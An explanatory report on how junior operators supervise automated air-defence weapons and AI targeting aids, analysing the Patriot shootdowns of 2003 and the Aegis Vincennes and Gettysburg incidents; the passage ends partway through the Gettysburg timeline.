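# Overseeing complex military AI with junior operators

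## Who supervises automated weapons, and what supervising requires

An automated weapon does part of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target without a person's direct control. Some air defence missiles have worked this way since the 1980s. Armed forces are now adding AI software that picks out possible targets in drone video or recommends what to strike. Software that recommends an identification or action but leaves the choice to a person is called a decision support system.

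The person supervising an automated weapon is seldom an expert in it. More often, the supervisor is a junior operator, such as an enlisted soldier or sailor or a newly commissioned officer, in the first years of service and with weeks or months of training on the equipment. How many of the system's mistakes a junior operator can catch depends partly on training and partly on displays, time and authority.

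### The crew at the console

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Three people sit in its engagement control station, a shelter on a five-ton truck: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, White visited a battalion in the Gulf region where one tactical control officer was a first lieutenant and a senior tactical control assistant was a corporal. The lieutenant said that operators have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at a target.

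The officer authorises the shot and the enlisted assistant launches the missile. The assistant has had 10 weeks of basic training, according to the U.S. Army's *AIT Advanced Individual Training* page, and a job course of almost 20 weeks. According to the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019), that course also covers the radar, the antenna mast, the power plant and driving a heavy truck, and simulated air battles come only in the last of its three phases. Some graduates go straight to units already deployed. An instructor told the Tribune that an 18-year-old can end up in charge of the system.

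In June 2025, about 44 soldiers with two Patriot batteries stayed behind to defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against an Iranian missile attack. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain and the youngest a 21-year-old private with less than two years in the military, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*.

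Operators also have little experience in the post. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the Army. The 15 serving operators averaged 2.9 years with the system, while the eight trainers averaged 13.

### From manual control to full autonomy

The usual terms classify weapons by how much the machine does before a person has to act. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) treats control as a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. The clearest practical difference between the levels is what happens if the operator does nothing.

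| Level of control | What the machine does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Little or none of the task | No shot |
| In the loop | Proposes a target and waits for approval | No shot |
| On the loop (supervisory control) | Selects and engages targets by itself, while a person can stop it | The system fires |
| Full autonomy | Selects and engages targets, and nobody can intervene | The system fires |

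Patriot has a mode for each of the two middle rows, and the crew changes between them with a switch. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. A confused or distracted crew may therefore let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

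Automatic mode exists because an engagement against a ballistic missile is, in Hawley's account, too fast and complicated for people to take direct part in. But the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few chances for the crew to influence what the system is doing short of stopping it.

### What the overseer has to do

To stop a wrong engagement, an operator has to notice that something is off, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and act in time. On Patriot, the last chance comes after launch, when the crew can still abort a missile in flight. Well before any of this, according to Drzymala and colleagues, the crew also has to set the system up for the mission and change those settings when conditions change.

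Supervising automated weapons depends on situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a new track, the system's record of a detected object's position, course and assigned identity, appears on the screen. An operator with good situation awareness sees that the object is descending, remembers that friendly fighters return along that route at about that hour, and expects it to slow down and turn for the runway. If it speeds up instead, the operator knows at once to reconsider whether it is a friendly fighter.

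Noticing is hard because nearly all of the watch is uneventful. Patriot operators on deployment work shifts of 12 to 24 hours. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the problem described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Staying alert is also hard to practise, because soldiers rarely work watches that long before they deploy.

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it did not flag. For instance, a maintenance fault may weaken a system's ability to identify threats, and an operator who does not know about this effect will keep accepting its identifications. Drzymala and colleagues concluded from cases like this that automation bias can come from a lack of knowledge as well as from a lazy habit of agreeing.

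Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice from a machine. A crew that insists on checking every track by hand during a mass missile attack will run out of time. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from naval aviation. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who grabbed the stick anyway would commit a wrongful override, which means reversing a machine output that was correct.

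Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's work on how experts choose under time pressure. The expert recognises a pattern from earlier cases, recalls what worked then, imagines whether it would work now, and acts, with little weighing of options. This is quick, but it requires experience of earlier cases, and a novice with 30 seconds has only the procedure and what the screen shows.

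Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people, but then leave a person in place to judge when the machine is wrong. Hawley and Mares call this the Catch-22 of supervisory control.

The soldiers in the 2019 interviews ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm the mission. They put an incomplete understanding of how the system works first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second to last, at 3.0, and most of the soldiers said Army training had made them alert to it in firing decisions. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, were more worried about it. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that soldiers need to know the system well to see how they might rely on it too much, but they could not test this with only 26 usable rankings. The junior soldiers may be right that automation bias is a small problem for them, but their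 low ranking is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because operators who trust a machine too much do not usually know it.

### When skill is the limit

A binding constraint is the one that currently limits a result, so loosening any other achieves little until that one is loosened. Where the weapon operator's skill is the binding constraint, better sensors or a formal right of veto will add little safety.

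Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a system begins 100 wrong engagements. The crew notices something odd in 90% of them, understands what is wrong in 20% of those, and stops the engagement in time in 80% of the cases it has understood. It then prevents 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14 of the 100. A perfect display that raised noticing to 100% would bring the figure to 16. Training that raised understanding from 20% to 60% would bring it to 43. Without a right of veto the figure is zero, so the veto is necessary, but in the hands of this crew it is worth only 14 engagements in 100. (The sum leaves out correct engagements that the crew wrongly stops. A crew that vetoed everything would catch all 100 errors and defend nothing.)

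Hawley and Mares think operator skill is the binding constraint. They cite more than ten years of US Navy research, begun after the Navy shot down an airliner in 1988, and conclude from it that operators of marginal skill cannot build the necessary situation awareness however sophisticated their equipment. A later Patriot trial is consistent with that view. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a test of new software written to correct faults found in the 2003 Iraq war. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The trial shows that better software was not enough, but it doesn't establish that skill was the binding constraint, because those conditions included equipment failures such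 as dropped tracks and lost network links, and there was no expert crew on the same software for comparison.

How far junior operators fall short is also uncertain. Hawley and Mares quote an estimate that any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to turn a novice into an entry-level expert. A 20-week course at 40 hours a week comes to 800 hours, and not all of those concern air battles. Even an operator with 2.9 years on Patriot may fall short, because the estimate refers to hands-on practice with a coach, and a Patriot soldier also spends time moving and maintaining equipment. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley also blames the Army's personnel system for moving people on before they become competent. The 5,000 hours are a rule of thumb for complex work in general, so they are better read as a sign of the scale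 of the gap than as a pass mark for missile crews.

Hawley went further in 2017 with his best-known claim, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated system. In the 2011 article he had said only that the combination "can result in" one. If the 2017 claim is right, a weapon that is nominally on the loop belongs in the bottom row of the table whenever its crew is inadequately trained.

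The claim is worth testing because it makes a fairly specific prediction that the same engagements would happen without the crew. Evidence that junior crews stop a good share of wrong engagements while allowing nearly all the right ones would count against it. The claim could also be too generous to the crew, since a crew prone to wrongful overrides might do worse than no crew.

The word "inadequately" is a harder problem, because Hawley admits he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. If every crew that misses an error counts as inadequately trained, the claim is true by definition and uninformative. He also suspects that people in general cannot reliably supervise a complex automated system. If so, the main limit is the difficulty of the task rather than the junior operator's skill, and more training would help less than the rest of his argument implies.

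### More machines, and two expectations about skill

For decades this was mostly a problem for air defence crews, but it is now spreading to ordinary units. US soldiers routinely operate increasingly complex drone systems on top of their regular jobs, according to an officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He ran operations for an 82nd Airborne Division battalion deployed to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. At one launch site there, a single processor could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once. Across a brigade, there could be hundreds of feeds, and soldiers would have to confirm or reject an even larger number of machine-generated detections.

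The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that in Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate the targets. That is up to one target every 50 seconds. The load on each analyst depends on how many share the work, but approval could easily become a reflex. A system with a person formally in the loop would then offer little more protection than one that fires by itself. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones already attack incoming drones without a person approving each attack. The Cipher Brief also reports that both sides in the US and Israeli war with Iran have used thousands of cheap semiautonomous attack drones.

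Armed forces have two opposing expectations of automated weapons. One is that automation lowers the skill a person needs, because the machine does the flying, tracking or aiming. The other is that it raises the skill needed to supervise, because people handle only the unusual cases and get less practice at everything else. Both can be true of the same drone. The officer from the 82nd Airborne found that flying ability mattered less than before, but soldiers had to get better at spotting false detections and noticing when an algorithm's performance had degraded.

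The right expectation for deciding who gets the job depends on how often the machine makes errors that a person could catch. In a carrier catapult launch, the machine hardly ever makes such errors, and the pilot does best to leave the controls alone. Patriot's developers, by Hawley's account, similarly assumed that automation would remove many of the human errors seen in older air defence systems and reduce the need for training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army lowered the experience level of its Patriot crews and cut their training. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

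## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, according to Hawley. Nine stopped Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two brought down a British Tornado bomber in the early hours of 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, Patriot had reported an incoming enemy missile that did not exist, and the people supervising it did not catch the mistake in time.

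### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar detects by comparing its flight with stored descriptions of known threats. The measurements include speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The operator's screen then shows a symbol for the type of threat, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. An anti-radiation missile threatens the battery itself, because Patriot cannot find targets without its radar.

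Patriot checks separately whether the object is friendly by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. But Patriot also counts the lack of a reply as a sign that the object is a missile. If a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment breaks down, the crew loses its best evidence that the aircraft is friendly, and the computer is more likely to classify it as a missile.

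The crew must supply information the computer lacks, such as which friendly aircraft are due back and by what route, and has little time to do so. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives a rough timeline for an engagement. Detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds. The officer and the assistant then have 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds.

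The Patriot needs the crew's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control to the computer, which is different from sharing the work with it.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is far easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and the Army judged it a success, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

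Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for having few "decision leverage points" short of stopping the engagement. An operator might want to hold fire on one doubtful track, for example, while the computer dealt with the others. In 2003 the crew's main options were much cruder. They could change the mode, stop the engagement, abort a missile in flight, or put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing at anything, including real missiles.

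### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Ground crew tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query after that. The most likely reason was a power supply failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew didn't know that theirs had failed.

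Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, Mode 1. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its communications were poor. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor. The poor communications also limited what the crew knew about other aircraft nearby.

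At about 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado had begun its descent to the base, and its flight now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. Their rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing both airmen at once. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command later found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

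Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The three minutes include the missile's flight, so they may be compatible with the board's one minute. The 10 seconds are harder to reconcile with either figure, and Hawley doesn't explain where they come from. The board had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its figure is probably the most reliable. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

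It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. Bertuccelli reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and Hawley blames both accidents on the way the Army used that mode. But the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. If so, human approval was part of the process and did not prevent the shootdown. The crew had little information except the symbol and the missing IFF reply, and the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the symbol.

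It is also unclear how junior the crew were. The board called them fully trained, FlightGlobal called them newly trained, and a press report in the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. All three descriptions could be true of soldiers straight out of a course. More usefully, the board found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and taught too little about the threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms.

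### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, relations between pilots and Patriot crews were tense. Bertuccelli lists an incident two days later in which a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16 and the F-16 fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

Patriot units also changed their procedures, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. As Hawley describes it, crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could then prepare an engagement but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This gave people a veto, but it also meant that making a launcher ready could now fire a missile.

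On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed public account of what happened on the ground. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the Patriot battalion involved but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him the screen at Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and it also appeared at the battalion's command post.

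Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired two missiles. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but according to Riggs, the missiles had launched before anyone could check. The screens then showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and the crews celebrated.

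The published accounts disagree on what the crews were tracking. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the public summary of that investigation did not explain why. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. He says the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and locked on to the nearest real object, White's aircraft.

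The speed reading could have exposed the mistake if Central Command is right, but if Hawley is right, the false track may have shown the speed of a missile, and checking it would have been useless. The question may never be settled, because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to Riggs.

### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

After Army boards of inquiry had examined the details of each engagement, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

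Hawley's 2007 report begins its explanation of the shootdowns with Patriot's design. The developers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Hawley's team called this "undisciplined automation".

Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the fault, and information about it never reached the training courses or the operating procedures. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. After the system's apparent success in 1991, the Patriot community's attitude was one of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

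Crews practised air battles much as they practised packing up and moving the equipment, by drilling a routine until they made no mistakes. Units then took good performance in the drills as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both at the battery and in the battalion command post above it. The team believed that this training and staffing led to automation bias.

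The part about trust and training is well supported. The British board said in almost the same words that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A month after the laboratory's briefing, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing and surprising scenarios. This agreement counts for a little less than it seems to, because British and American investigators shared their evidence. Hawley had also warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He therefore came to the investigation with a theory, but it deserves some credit for predicting the problem 11 years in advance.

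The explanation is weaker on why these two engagements went wrong and others didn't. The training, culture and personnel rules applied to Patriot units in general, and the team did not compare the crews who fired with crews who held fire. Hawley admits in his 2017 paper that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than they can predict when or how often.

Riggs' reporting also partly contradicts the claim that crews did not know about the fault. Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, and an internal Army report later found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. But the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18 had seen the problem itself. In the weeks before the war, Riggs watched false missiles appear on its screens in Kuwait, and one of its officers wrote daily reports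 about them to higher command. The soldiers tried to work out how to tell false tracks from real ones, but they had no way to practise because the manufacturer's trainer could not make Patriot reproduce the false tracks.

The fatal track didn't look like any of the false ones the operators had seen. Their experience may even have made it more convincing. An operator who knows that a system makes mistakes also needs to be able to tell which of its reports are wrong.

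Trusting the system was not always foolish either. Bertuccelli points out that letting a real ballistic missile through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the missile would kill 1,000 people, the shootdown would kill 10, and *p* is the probability that the track is a real missile, then holding fire kills 1,000*p* people on average and firing kills 10(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 10/1,010, or about 1%. On these numbers, a crew should fire if it thinks the chance of a real missile is above about 1%, even if the track is very probably false.

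This calculation leaves out the supply of interceptors, which matters because Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war. It also applies only to ballistic missiles aimed at large numbers of people. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens a radar and the few soldiers near it. If the missile would kill about as many people as mistakenly shooting down an aircraft, the crew should fire only when it thinks the missile is more likely real than not. The threshold is lower if losing the radar would expose nearby troops to attack. Even then, there was much less reason to fire quickly at the Tornado's track than at the F/A-18's, but the crews had learned to respond to both in the same way.

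### What a better-trained crew could have caught

Much of what went wrong with the Tornado was beyond any Patriot crew's control. Crews could not see or repair the aircraft's IFF, and they had not chosen the broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. The planners who wrote the aircraft's return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Communications equipment was also missing, and training could not have supplied it.

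A better-trained crew might still have doubted the symbol. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, so a crew that knew the procedure could have considered that the track was an aircraft coming in to land. It could also have known that a missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of a threat than usual while the Mode 1 codes were missing. Those doubts might have been enough to make the crew wait if it had a minute to decide, but it is hard to see how even an expert would have reached that judgement in only 10 seconds. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so crews have to practise this judgement beforehand.

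The crew at Echo Battery had less chance of recognising the F/A-18's track as false. The symbol was credible, other batteries seemed to confirm it, and the predicted impact was at their own position. The order to make the launchers ready was a mistake that could have been prevented by knowing which mode the batteries were in and what would happen when a launcher became ready, without any understanding of radar interference. Training or an on-screen warning could have supplied that knowledge. The officer who gave the order was a level above the junior operator at the console and was responsible for supervising several batteries.

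Whether someone should have aborted the missiles in flight is more controversial. The Army's board thought there was enough evidence to abort them and recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The crews had behaved as the Army had taught them to. He also doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

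The same night, about 100 miles further south, Alpha Battery was tracking the other F/A-18 in White's formation when the jet's symbol changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, according to Riggs' sources, but they were further back and had time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. It had the authority to shoot, but its officers decided not to trust the system.

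These cases count against the strongest version of Hawley's claim that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automated in practice, because at least some crews did stop mistaken engagements. Alpha's crew had time that Echo's lacked, but there is no sign that it was more expert. Echo's restraint the following day is weaker evidence, because it came right after a fatal accident, and a crew that no longer trusts its screen might also ignore a real missile. All of this depends on one reporter's unnamed sources.

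Expertise did prevent a mistaken shootdown on another occasion, before the war. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when the symbol for an incoming missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

### What changed, and what had not by 2017

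Some of the most direct fixes did not involve Patriot operators. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations of the board of inquiry and of the Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the board's work. The commander wanted the Tornado modified so that every kind of IFF failure would set off a warning in the cockpit. He also wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off. With either measure, the Tornado crew would probably have learned that their IFF was not working in time to act.

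In Hawley's view, the most important American change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch, and the Air Force took over authority for Patriot shots. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators how to query the system about its classifications.

The Army also introduced a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby as a way to prevent automatic launches. Hawley explains in the Armed Forces Journal that Weapon Safe makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent before it engages a track. The crew no longer has to give a preparatory order that also fires the weapon, so a repeat of the tactical director's mistake should be much less likely. Weapon Safe doesn't protect against a false track that looks real, because a crew that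 believes the track will consent.

The Army was slower to change training and careers. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who had concluded from a recent trial that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team had shown crews and instructors a new way of training, and units could get the extra simulators that went with it. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

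By 2017, Hawley still saw no substantial increase in the length of training. Most of the changes were additions to the old courses, and operators moved on from air battle jobs before they became really proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for. Two years later, the Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed still ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as their most serious problem.

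Present evidence does not support adding the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to Patriot's record. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Later press reports, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti fighter, but Janes described that attribution as uncorroborated. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the cause only as friendly fire.

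## Two Aegis shootdowns, in 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot. It links a ship's radar, computers and missiles to defend it and nearby ships against air attack. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the Navy's own F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea and hit one. The two crew members of that jet ejected and survived.

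The two crews made nearly opposite mistakes. The Vincennes crew acted against accurate Aegis data on the airliner, while the Gettysburg crew believed a picture of the sky whose main inputs had failed.

### From the console to the captain

The crew of an Aegis ship fights from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens. Between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch there at any time under a tactical action officer, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). Some track aircraft and missiles, while others watch for ships and submarines.

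Like Patriot, Aegis has settings that determine how much of the work it does by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University comparison of Army and Navy practice, describes the main ones.

| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks objects | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
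| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Sends IFF queries, assigns identities and removes likely clutter | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. In both shootdowns, a captain made the decision to fire.

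The captain depends heavily on what other people tell him. Console operators read a track's speed, altitude and IFF reply from their screens and pass them on by headset, often while listening to a different conversation in each ear. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Indian Air Force officer Shukla's analysis of the Navy's investigation, three people on the Gettysburg took part in the decision to fire: the anti-air warfare commander, the tactical action officer and the captain.

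The tactical action officer selects an unknown track and tries to identify it. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that an unknown track heading for the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would suggest an F/A-18 to him, and that the ship's other systems would soon confirm it. But if a drone is flying on the same bearing at a lower altitude, the sailors or the radar may swap the two tracks. He thought identifying tracks was hard with a couple of aircraft and extremely hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

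Radar clutter adds to the work. In the sandy air of the Red Sea, radar can show what looks like an object racing towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanishing. Sailors get so used to deleting these false tracks that the former commander feared they could delete the track of a real missile. He also said crews seldom stay together, because some sailors leave for new assignments between training and deployment.

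### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, as Kahn and colleagues note, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

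Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the ship's computer recordings with the crew's testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb from take-off, to more than 12,000 feet when the ship fired | A descent towards the ship |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, an air traffic control mode for civil and military aircraft | Mode 2, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
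| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because the radar could not tell | An F-14 |

The way the console worked probably caused the IFF mistake. The sailor who reported the Mode 2 reply had selected the airliner on his screen, but he had to separately set the distance from which his equipment read IFF replies. Investigators thought he had left it set to the distance of the airport, where a military aircraft was sending replies.

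Investigators found no equipment fault that would explain the reported descent. The altitude appeared as a number, so an operator had to compare it with earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The Navy's later research on displays addressed this problem. The investigators attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that sailors who already believed a fighter was attacking had unconsciously made the data fit that belief. This is plausible, but the recordings show only the computer's data, so they can't confirm what the sailors were thinking.

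Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. Fogarty's findings support the first claim, but the second goes too far. Aegis measured the altitude correctly and received the correct IFF reply, but it did not label the track as an airliner. The ship had labelled it an assumed enemy because of where it took off, and a Mode 3 reply could not rule out a fighter because fighters can send one too. Someone still had to conclude from the climb, the reply and the civilian air route that the aircraft was probably an airliner.

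The Vincennes crew trusted a real IFF reading that belonged to a different aircraft, and they trusted each other's spoken reports over an altitude that anyone at a console could have looked up. It is also a little misleading to say that they overrode the machine, because nobody looked at a correct identification and rejected it. This is not really algorithm aversion, and a crew with more faith in Aegis might have made the same mistake. An analyst who compared the two shootdowns for the American Homefront Project (2025) drew the lesson that a screen can be deceptive, but the altitude on the Vincennes's screens was right.

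The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing that the track might be a threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him but fired without knowing whether it was. Fogarty found that the captain had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him.

### What had failed before December 2024

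The Gettysburg was the most advanced working cruiser of its class, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, and its air defences had recently been upgraded. It ran air and missile defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.

To recognise friendly aircraft, the crew relied mainly on IFF and on Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. According to Shukla, in the last week the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 faults a day in the encrypted IFF mode. In the five hours before the shootdown, IFF failed and had to be reset five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command.

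The ship had also spent little time with the aircraft it was protecting. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise with the whole group before the deployment to two days. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined on 18 December, three days before the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships in the Red Sea.

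The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning that strike. They had a few printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters would hand over targets to the ship's missiles. Sailors in the combat information center did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return.

### The night of the shootdown

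The times below are in UTC. It was still 21 December in UTC but already 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:15 p.m. | The Gettysburg loses Link 16, which returns just after 9 p.m. |
| 11:23 p.m. | The ship detects two incoming tracks |
| 11:24 or 11:25 p.m. | It fires a missile at the first track |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires a missile at the second |
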